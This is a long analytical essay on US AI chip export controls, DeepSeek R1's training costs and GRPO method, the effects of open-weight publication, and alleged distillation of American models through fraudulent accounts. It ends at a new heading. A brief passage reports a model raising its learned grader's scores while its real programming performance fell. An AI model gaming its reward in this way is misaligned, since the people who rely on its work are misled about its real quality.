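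R1's test scores, on the other hand, could hardly have counted against the view. Amodei writes that he does not believe the controls were ever meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. Yet the 2022 rule required a licence for even a single chip above the limits. His description fits what controls can realistically achieve better than it fits what the rule said. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington think tank, later went further, saying the controls were meant to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress, not to erase it (FDD, 2025). Without a figure for how much slower, that claim is compatible with almost any Chinese success.

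"The effect comes later" is a claim that someone can refute only if it comes with a date and a size. Amodei and CSIS supplied several:

| Forecast | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" arrives, most likely in 2026–2027 | Amodei | No such AI by the end of 2027 |
| Building it takes millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars | Amodei | A developer builds it with far fewer chips |
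| If China cannot get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies have such models, at least for a time | Amodei | A Chinese developer has one at about the same time without those chips |
| The period when several companies can make good reasoning models ends rapidly | Amodei | Companies with few chips continue to match the leaders |
| The largest American companies' lead over DeepSeek in chips, perhaps two to three times in January 2025, grows greatly | Amodei | The ratio stays about the same or shrinks |
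| The American lead in AI is no more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive controls | CSIS | A longer lead |
| China has millions of Huawei AI chips by about early 2027, much weaker than Nvidia's for training | CSIS | Far fewer chips, or chips as good as Nvidia's |

In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after the essay, Amodei widened the critical period to "2026, 2027, or at the latest, 2030". He said two years was the largest lead he could imagine, but he thought it was still worth having because American companies could use perhaps six months of it to make their models safe. He had written in the essay that a temporary lead might become a lasting one if AI systems help to build better AI systems.

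The last row of the table complicates the third. If Huawei supplies China with millions of chips, Amodei's condition, read literally, has failed, so his forecast makes sense only if it refers to chips about as good as Nvidia's. He also made it conditional on "well-enforced" controls. The Trump administration has since relaxed the limits on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Supporters of the controls can therefore blame a strong Chinese model on lax policy, unless its developer had only a small fraction of the computing power behind the American models it matched.

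## The case that published weights escape chip suppliers altogether

The dispute over chips is about who can train a strong model. Some writers think it misses what was new in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a developer outside the US-led group of chip suppliers, released the weights of a near-frontier model it had trained. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 US Commerce Department report, had earlier warned that other states could use American models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. Washington can regulate the American developers of such models, but it has no such authority over DeepSeek.

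### From chip sales to downloads

Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A few states supply the inputs for training strong models, above all advanced chips.
2. By acting together, these states can limit who trains such models.
3. If one capable developer outside the group publishes its weights, the model becomes available in every country.
4. A supplier group that leaves out a single willing publisher therefore limits training but not use.

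A handful of companies in allied countries can keep chips from a buyer by refusing to sell, but keeping a model from a user requires every developer with a comparable model to keep its weights private. Suppose ten developers have such a model, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping it closed. The chance that all ten do so is only about 35%. These figures are invented, and real developers don't decide independently because they watch one another, but keeping all such models closed gets harder as more companies reach the same level.

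Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) comes close to this argument. It accepts that export controls gain time, but holds that they can no longer determine who leads in AI, because models are much harder to contain than physical goods. It applies the same reasoning to proposals to stop American developers from publishing their models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model themselves, so under such a ban they would turn to Chinese models, and China's own progress would probably be no slower.

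The second and third steps are in some tension. If suppliers could fully control who trains strong models, no outsider would have one to publish. The argument therefore works only up to the level outsiders can reach despite the controls. DeepSeek reached o1's level with H800s. If Amodei is right that the best models will soon need millions of chips, and the controls keep those chips out of China, outside publishers will have only weaker models to give away.

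American companies can also publish their models, as Meta has done with Llama, because the chip rules don't restrict what an American buyer does with a model it trains. A country that cannot import the chips can still download models that others trained on them.

### Control at other points

Some analysts accept that chip suppliers cannot control how published weights are used, and find this alarming. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still help only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

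Khawam opens with a case involving hosted access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that such a rule is hard to sustain while similar models are available elsewhere. Still, the letter took two leading models offline, which no government could have done to R1 once people had copied its weights.

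Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that the decision should come before release because open-weight models have "no undo button". They add that one company may publish what another considers too dangerous. Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as possibly carrying a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it kept the weights private. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 then scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks, and anyone could download it. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's risk tests, which makes the comparison less alarming than it sounds. Two models that are equally good at mathematics can differ in how much they would help someone make a weapon.

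As a remedy, the report proposes tiers of access. Most models would remain open to all. Developers would give the weights of riskier models only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could test a model in a sandbox without being able to copy it. Government AI safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds. Some models might never be safe enough for any open tier, and the report accepts that most of the world could then go without them.

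This moves the point of control from the chipmaker to the developer but leaves the same gap, since one developer that ignores the tiers makes its model available to everyone. A legal duty would be firmer than a voluntary standard. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level, like any other AI company. However, the United States would struggle to enforce such a duty on a company in Hangzhou or Beijing. Control before release needs the agreement of every state with a capable developer. There are few such states, but China is one of them, whereas a group of chip suppliers can act without China.

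### The case against restriction

The other camp also accepts that weights escape the suppliers, and largely welcomes it. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access may simply move the risk somewhere less visible. If governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI through unsupervised informal channels, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some demand to move to providers beyond the reach of Western rules.

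The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. People clearly evade rules on chips and rules at work, but neither example involves a restriction on open weights or shows how much use the rules prevented. Gomes concedes that limits on access can reduce real risks in some cases, which makes his claim more modest than the title suggests.

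The argument about dependence is stronger, because most countries cannot train such models. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters and China has about 15%, by the estimate Gomes uses. Published weights let everyone else start from a finished model. Sylvester Quansah made this case for Africa in *DeepSeek R1: Implications of a New AI Era for Africa*, a 2025 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Developers there could adapt R1 to Swahili, Hausa or Amharic, or build financial services on it, without asking anyone's permission.

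Quansah also hopes that African countries could build models of the same class on small budgets. This hope is much less well supported, because it relies on the reported training cost of under $6 million, which, as Amodei objected, left out the research behind the final run.

Gomes also cites work on DeepSeek from India whose conclusion about dependence is nearly the opposite of his. Nandi and Balasubramani (2025), in *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation*, agree that open weights make it easier to build small, specialised models. But they expect companies to arrange their work around DeepSeek until switching becomes expensive and domestic models struggle to find users. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* similarly warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models would replace one European dependency with another. ISAS (2026), a research institute in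 Singapore, is more hopeful about India and recommends open-source collaboration, public-private partnerships and gradually building domestic skills.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating DeepSeek's app and its weights as the same thing. Nandi and Balasubramani report that India accounts for 20% of DeepSeek's monthly users. Those users depend on the company's servers, but a business that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever DeepSeek or the Chinese government does next. The business may still have to pay to switch models later.

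Gomes's own remedy depends on chip suppliers, specifically Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. He wants new chips to contain a tamper-proof module that can confirm how their owner uses them, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system. Gomes admits that older chips without the module would keep working for years. A chipmaker outside the system, such as Huawei, could also sell chips that lack the module, so the system would still be vulnerable to a single outsider.

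### Running the model still takes chips

The main objection to the claim that published weights escape chip suppliers altogether is that weights still need chips to run. Gomes compares weights to the encryption software whose export the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s. Weights can be copied like that software, but running them takes far more hardware. Encryption works on an ordinary computer, while a single copy of the full R1 needs at least a server full of data-centre chips, and serving a large number of users takes many servers. Quansah says that African countries lack the computing power both to train and to deploy such models.

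In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, compares open weights with the expensive network equipment that Huawei sold to developing countries on cheap Chinese state credit. The weights are free, but chips, cloud services and trained engineers cost money, and a supplier can gain influence by providing them. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

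For ordinary use, the need for chips limits who can run a model independently more than who can use one. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all quickly added DeepSeek's models to their cloud services, so customers with no chips of their own could rent access. According to RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, only Italy banned DeepSeek nationwide. But Washington has some influence over rented access that it lacks over the weights themselves. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order could cause a hospital system in a country without its own data centres to lose a service, even though the weights would still be free to download.

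The objection offers little reassurance about misuse by small groups. DeepSeek served its users worldwide with about 1,800 chips, and a dozen people need only a tiny fraction of that. They can rent a server by giving an innocent reason, or run one of the smaller distilled models on cheaper hardware. The kind of diplomatic pressure that worked on Malaysia has no effect on a group that nobody has identified.

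States fall somewhere in between. An intelligence service can probably find a few hundred chips even under strict controls, and that may be enough for analysts or weapons research. Nandi and Balasubramani report that China has used DeepSeek in research on its most advanced warplanes. Deploying a model across a whole army or civil service takes far more computing power, so chip controls could slow that, but this barrier is getting lower. Sharma reports that when DeepSeek released a new model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day.

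### A small and unreliable group of publishers

The argument holds as long as one capable developer publishes its weights, but there may not always be one. Few companies can train a model near the frontier, and most of those keep their weights private. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift identifies the French company Mistral as the closest to a frontier-class open developer outside the United States and China. Six national model projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, have built wholly or partly on Mistral's models. If Meta stopped publishing its strongest models, many national projects would need to find another base to build on next.

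The supply of open weights from China is also uncertain. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues asked whether Beijing would keep letting its companies give away strategically valuable models. Beijing has since announced draft export controls, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) sees as a possible retreat from open weights. Companies can also attach conditions. R1's MIT licence let anyone host the model commercially, but Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before they offer Kimi K3.

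Sharma thinks users' real dependence is on the developer for the next model, which no one else can supply, though they keep the one they have. She considers this dependence shallow for now, because a ministry can still retrain on an American model within months. Developers of the leading regional models in Southeast Asia mix American and Chinese bases to limit the same dependence. For ordinary users, then, one publisher is enough to defeat a supplier group each time it releases a model, but they can't count on later releases. A business that planned on a steady supply of free near-frontier models could end up several generations behind.

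That is less reassuring about small groups. If a published model can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so after its developer stops publishing. A later ban would still have some value, because it would keep newer and perhaps more dangerous models from these groups.

For states, the effect of publication depends on whether they have their own developers. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* (2025) points out that publishing a model adds risk only to the extent that it gives someone an ability they could not get otherwise. China may already have access to powerful closed models, while smaller states and armed groups rely more on open ones. The Chinese army did not need DeepSeek to publish R1, since the Chinese government could have obtained the model from a Chinese company anyway. Publication made more difference to governments without such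 a company.

### If open models trail by months

The strongest closed models may also be several months ahead of any downloadable model. A supplier group would then control access to the best models for a time, even if it could not restrict last year's.

Most ordinary users would hardly notice the delay. A model that could translate documents or correct code in January can still do so in December, and a government that wants a chatbot in its own language gains more from being able to adapt a model than from having the latest one. It matters more to software companies whose competitors use the best closed models.

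Once a closed model shows a dangerous ability, its developer and the authorities have some months to prepare for misuse by small groups before an open model has the same ability. They can repair vulnerable software or tighten checks on laboratory supplies. The delay helps only if they use it, and some defences take years to build.

The delay is most valuable against rival states, because military and intelligence advantages are relative. A government does not gain much from a model that can find flaws in computer systems if its opponent used a better model to find and repair them six months earlier. Chip controls can therefore still be useful against rival states without stopping anyone from getting published models, provided that the controls hold outside developers back.

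## What R1 was built with: chips, money, method and other models' outputs

Chip controls can hold outside developers back only if building a strong model requires a lot of controlled hardware. In January 2025, many people took R1 as proof that it doesn't, and the cost they quoted was usually about $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure for V3's final training run. It disclosed R1's own cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the technical paper.

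### The published costs

DeepSeek measures computing in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and prices each at $2, the rent it assumes for an H800. The V3 figures below come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The R1 figures come from the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
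|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| *V3 subtotal* | *2,788,000* | *$5,576,000* |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Writing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| *R1 subtotal* | *147,000* | *$294,000* |
| Both together | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

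V3's main training used 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s took 3.7 days to process each trillion, or about 180,000 chip-hours, for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reaches the same total, but it uses DeepSeek's own rate, so it confirms only the arithmetic.

V3's design allows a rough check of DeepSeek's reported chip-hours. V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token in training, so 14.8 trillion tokens take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that averages about 386 trillion operations per second per chip. An H800's maximum is about 990 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, and twice that on the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used for much of the work. Reaching 39% of the 16-bit maximum is ordinary for a large training run, so DeepSeek's figure doesn't imply unusual efficiency.

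The work specific to R1 took only 5% of the combined hours. Press reports disagree about how many chips DeepSeek used for it. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gives 648, while a Reuters story, CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, gives 512. The supplement writes the number as "64*8", and its cost table settles what that means:

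- R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours. On 512 chips that makes 101,376 chip-hours, which matches the table's 101,000. On 648 chips it would make 128,304.
- R1 trained for about 80 hours. On 512 chips that makes 40,960 chip-hours, against the table's 41,000. On 648 chips it would make 51,840.

DeepSeek used 512 chips. The figure of 648 probably comes from a copy of the text in which "64*8" lost its asterisk. Reuters gives the right number of chips but counts only the last 80 hours of training. R1-Zero accounts for more than two-thirds of the cost, and DeepSeek could not have skipped it, because R1's first training examples came from R1-Zero's answers.

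Training R1 took less computing than some analysts had expected. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's computing out of its January paper because the figure would reveal how many chips it had. But the total of 147,000 chip-hours is modest, and it is plausible. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps in 198 hours, or one step every 69 seconds, and each step used 512 answers, one per chip. At the speed of V3's training, a chip needs six or seven seconds to train on an answer of 10,000 tokens. That leaves about a minute to generate the answer, which is demanding but feasible because a chip can generate many answers at once.

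### What the costs leave out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* confirms Amodei's point that the total excludes earlier research, including ablation experiments, which change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. These can be expensive. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months on one feature of V3, a more compact way for the model to store the text it is working on. The totals also leave out salaries and the cost of collecting data.

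The R1 table is also incomplete. It counts only H800 hours, although DeepSeek first tried the method on a smaller model with 30 billion weights, using A100s. DeepSeek also used an earlier R1-series model to improve the finished version of V3, which then helped write R1's training examples. Neither the V3 nor the R1 cost figures list that earlier model's cost separately.

Pricing the work at a rental rate also leaves out what DeepSeek paid for the hours its chips spent idle or on failed experiments, since it mostly ran its own data centres instead of renting by the hour. Patel and colleagues put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. These sums don't measure R1's cost either, because the same machines also served DeepSeek's users, trained its other models and handled High-Flyer's trading. Estimates for V3 that try to include its share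 of the research range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

DeepSeek also had help that no cost figure includes. In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a committee of the US Congress on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department that documents Nvidia had given the committee show that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train efficiently on the H800. The chairman does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the chip rules, and acknowledges that DeepSeek looked like any other commercial customer at the time. If this account is right, part of the efficiency that people credited to Chinese ingenuity came from the American supplier.

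The letter quotes Nvidia's internal reporting: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". But that sentence appears word for word in the abstract of DeepSeek's public report, and the letter's phrase about an "optimized co-design" of algorithms and hardware appears later in the same report. Nvidia's staff seem to have been repeating what DeepSeek had published, so the documents do not independently confirm the training hours.

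### DeepSeek's stock of chips

The research behind V3 and R1 used many more chips than the 2,048 in the final training run. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the oldest and best-documented part of that stock, a cluster of 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek's parent company built in 2021, before the United States had any rule against selling them to China. DeepSeek's engineers published this description 13 months before the *Nature* supplement, although Reuters reported that the supplement was the first time DeepSeek acknowledged owning A100s.

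An and colleagues chose a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server. They measured about 83% of the calculating speed of Nvidia's own servers and estimated that the whole cluster cost roughly half as much. DeepSeek's engineers were therefore saving money on hardware before the export controls gave them a reason to. DeepSeek evidently thought a couple of thousand chips were too few, since An and colleagues also wrote that AI developers need clusters of at least tens of thousands so that researchers can train several models at once.

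The H800s came next. DeepSeek documents 2,048 of them, and Patel and colleagues estimate that it had access to about 10,000. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has confirmed the H800s used for R1 arrived before the restrictions took effect. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but officials could check the statement against its sales records. V3's final training run would take about 3% of the 87.6 million chip-hours that 10,000 H800s would supply if they ran for a year.

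Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Their total includes the H800s and about 10,000 H100s, which leaves about 30,000 chips, presumably H20s. They mention H20 orders, so some of these may not have arrived by January 2025. The H20 was still legal to sell to China then, so most of the chips in the estimate were lawful. Commentators who reported "50,000 Hopper GPUs" as 50,000 H100s made the stock look more powerful and more suspicious than the estimate suggested.

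The H100s are disputed because exporters could not legally sell them to China without a licence. Patel and colleagues present the figure of 10,000 as a belief rather than a count. In June 2025 US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began. A senior official also said DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. Asia Times reported that Nvidia replied that its review showed DeepSeek using "lawfully acquired" H800s, not H100s.

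Neither side has published documents, and both Nvidia's denial and the officials' claim are weak evidence about smuggling. A chip that passes through a shell company doesn't appear in Nvidia's books as a sale to DeepSeek, and the officials spoke anonymously and did not say how they knew. "Access" could also mean that DeepSeek rented H100s in a data centre outside China. The chip rules of the time covered shipping chips, not using them over the internet.

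The case that DeepSeek used smuggled chips is somewhat stronger for its later models. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to the summary in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), intermediaries installed the chips in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the inspection, then took the servers apart and shipped the chips to China. Nvidia called this "farfetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it, according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*.

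Two months later a senior Trump administration official made a similar claim, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official declined to say how the government knew, and expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces of American chips before release. In November 2026 researchers reported finding traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Traces in a published model are better evidence than an anonymous statement because other researchers can look for them too. They show which chip a developer used, but not whether someone smuggled it into China or rented it elsewhere.

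None of this bears on how DeepSeek made R1, because Blackwells came too late for it.

| Chip | Number | Legal position | Known use for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 10,000 (An and colleagues) | Legal when bought in 2021 | Trials on a smaller model |
| H800 | 2,048 documented; about 10,000 estimated (Patel and colleagues) | Legal when bought, according to Nvidia | Training of V3 and R1 |
| H20 | Perhaps 30,000, some possibly on order | Still legal in January 2025 | None reported |
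| H100 | About 10,000 estimated; "large volumes", according to US officials | Barred from China without a licence; possibly smuggled, possibly rented abroad | None shown |
| Blackwell | Unknown | Barred from China; reportedly smuggled | None; too late for R1 |

DeepSeek could have done every training run it has reported for R1 on its 2,048 documented H800s. The chip-hours alone do not prove that it did, since an H100 calculates just as fast. V3's design is better evidence, because DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow links between chips, a limit the H100 does not have. If DeepSeek did have H100s, they would have mattered mostly for research, where extra chips let a company test more ideas.

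For R1, repeating a known training recipe took about 2,000 chips for two months, but finding that recipe took a stock of probably 20,000 or more, nearly all from Nvidia. Export controls have a realistic chance of limiting access to the larger stock. They have much less chance of limiting access to 2,000 chips, which are a small shipment in a trade worth billions of dollars a year.

### Why the reinforcement learning was cheap

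R1's stage of training cost about a nineteenth as much as V3's, yet it turned an ordinary language model into one that could compete with o1. This was partly due to the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had developed earlier as a simpler form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method most companies then used.

For each question, the model writes 16 answers, which differ because the program that runs it picks each token with some randomness. A simple program then scores each answer by comparing the final answer of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against a set of tests. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets a further reward for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

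GRPO then compares each answer with the other 15. It turns the rewards into a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 follow the format, so the format reward makes no difference. The average reward is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, about +1.73. Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the four correct answers more likely and the other twelve less likely.

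A correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

Two further terms in the formula keep training stable. One limits how much training can gain in a single step by making a good answer more probable. The other penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps so that the model could still change a great deal over the whole run.

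PPO gets its point of comparison from a second model, usually about as large as the first, which is trained to predict from a half-finished answer how good the final result will be. This takes a lot of memory and computing. The prediction is also difficult for long reasoning, because the first model may go back and correct a mistake that made the answer look hopeless. GRPO replaces the second model with the average of 16 scores.

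The *Nature* supplement compares PPO and GRPO on a smaller DeepSeek model. PPO did considerably worse on mathematics problems with its usual settings, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. So GRPO's advantage was mainly that it saved memory and trial runs, and a company with plenty of chips could have got much the same result with PPO.

DeepSeek also saved on training data and grading. R1-Zero needed only questions with checkable answers, not human-written solutions. The supplement lists 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. R1-Zero also needed no learned grader. Such graders take computing to train and run, and a model can learn to score well with them without getting better. When DeepSeek used one to reward helpful answers, the model's scores from the grader rose while its results on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore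 used such graders only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training round.

DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's answers to help train R1. It kept the correct and readable answers to a few thousand questions, had V3 tidy them up and had people check them. DeepSeek trained a new model on these examples, put it through a round of GRPO and used it to write about 600,000 worked solutions, again selected for correctness. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation. The full set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of the text V3 had trained on.

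That text is the main reason the last stage was cheap. V3's base model could solve 15.6% of the AIME problems before any of this training, so GRPO only had to make its better attempts more frequent. The later version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives R1-Zero's final score as 77.9%. With a weak starting model, the same $294,000 might have bought very little improvement, because most groups of 16 answers would have contained no correct one.

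The published sum also fits Amodei's account of the crossover point, since it falls within the $100,000 to $1 million range where he saw huge gains. R1-Zero's training suggests that more computing would have helped. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, answer lengths and scores both jumped. Longer answers also make training more expensive, so this stage may not remain as cheap as it was in 2025.

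### Did DeepSeek train on American models' outputs?

A developer can also save computing by training on the answers of someone else's model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025, soon after R1 came out. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had first raised its concerns privately. Patel and colleagues wrote at the end of January that part of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but they did not explain how they could tell.

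DeepSeek answered in the *Nature* supplement that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not intentionally include text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of that training. But it added that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. By January 2025, people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for two years, so any company that collected web pages would have collected some of them.

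The admission matters because DeepSeek also says that the base model, V3, had seen many worked solutions and that these helped it produce attempts worth rewarding. Some of those solutions may have come from OpenAI's models, but nobody has shown how many, or how much worse V3 would have been without them.

DeepSeek's denial covers the base model. For the later stages, DeepSeek says that R1-Zero and its successors produced the worked solutions, while V3 did the rewriting and some of the grading. R1-Zero is the strongest evidence for this account because it improved through rewards alone, with no examples from any other model at that stage. Copying o1 directly would also have been hard, since OpenAI did not show customers o1's full chain of reasoning. DeepSeek's account is less complete for the 200,000 examples on other subjects, some of which it reused from V3's training.

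The policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek created R1 through a "distillation attack", and noted that a DeepSeek paper describes using external data to improve the model. External data can mean web pages, textbooks or examination questions, all of which DeepSeek used, so the term does not by itself mean the outputs of an American model. For R1, the public evidence establishes accidental exposure to other models' outputs through web pages, while deliberate copying remains an allegation.

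The allegations about later models are more specific. Taipei Times reported that in February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee in a memo that DeepSeek was using distillation to train R1's successor and had found "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round OpenAI's defences. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

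Anthropic attributes over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek and says it traced the accounts to specific researchers there. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. This reconstruction can serve as training material when the model's original reasoning is hidden, even if the two differ. Other prompts had Claude grade answers so that its grades could be used as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not say when the campaign took place or mention R1.

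The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic's report attributes to DeepSeek would come to about 800 million tokens if each were as long as the average example in R1's fine-tuning set. That is nearly a fifth of that set, though far too little to replace the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train the base model. Distillation on this scale could noticeably improve the last stage of training, especially for skills that a simple program cannot score. DeepSeek accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges in the report, while MiniMax accounts for more than 13 million.

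US officials have since joined the accusations. The official who told Reuters about the Blackwells also said the new DeepSeek model had probably relied on distillation from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about "industrial-scale" campaigns (Moon, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, 2026). The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (AFP, *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals*, 2026).

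China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the advisory. The ministry is right about the technique, but its wide use does not answer the American companies' complaint that Chinese competitors used false accounts and broke the terms of service.

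It is still unknown how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the 2026 disclosures give numbers of accounts and exchanges but do not measure the effect on the resulting models. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, finds strong evidence that distillation occurs but thinks it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She explains that distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of building a model but cannot supply a whole one. She considers several other factors at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers and the theft of trade secrets by other means.

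Anthropic argues from its findings that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that export controls don't work, when much of that progress depends on American models. This is a fair warning about later models, but 150,000 exchanges are little evidence that it applies to DeepSeek. Anthropic's other argument, that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because doing it at scale takes advanced chips, is less convincing. Claude runs on chips operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen showed that training on a stronger model's answers takes less computing than reinforcement learning. A company with few chips can therefore use distillation to get more out of them. Only the firms that provide the American models can refuse its requests, and Anthropic reports that when it closes one fraudulent account, another replaces it.

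## How far the weights travelled and who could run them

Once DeepSeek put R1's weights online, nobody needed a training cluster to get a copy, but people disagree about how much a copy is worth. Taboga argues that customers buy a service, which needs software to manage the model's work, tools such as a web browser, a source of current information, chips to run everything on, and a contract that makes someone answerable when things go wrong, as well as the weights. Taboga thinks the organisations able to build all this around a downloaded model are an important but small part of the market.

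Most of the world may have been unable to run the weights DeepSeek released. That depends on how much hardware R1 needs, whether people could rent that hardware, and how much of R1's ability the smaller versions keep.

### Downloads and derived models

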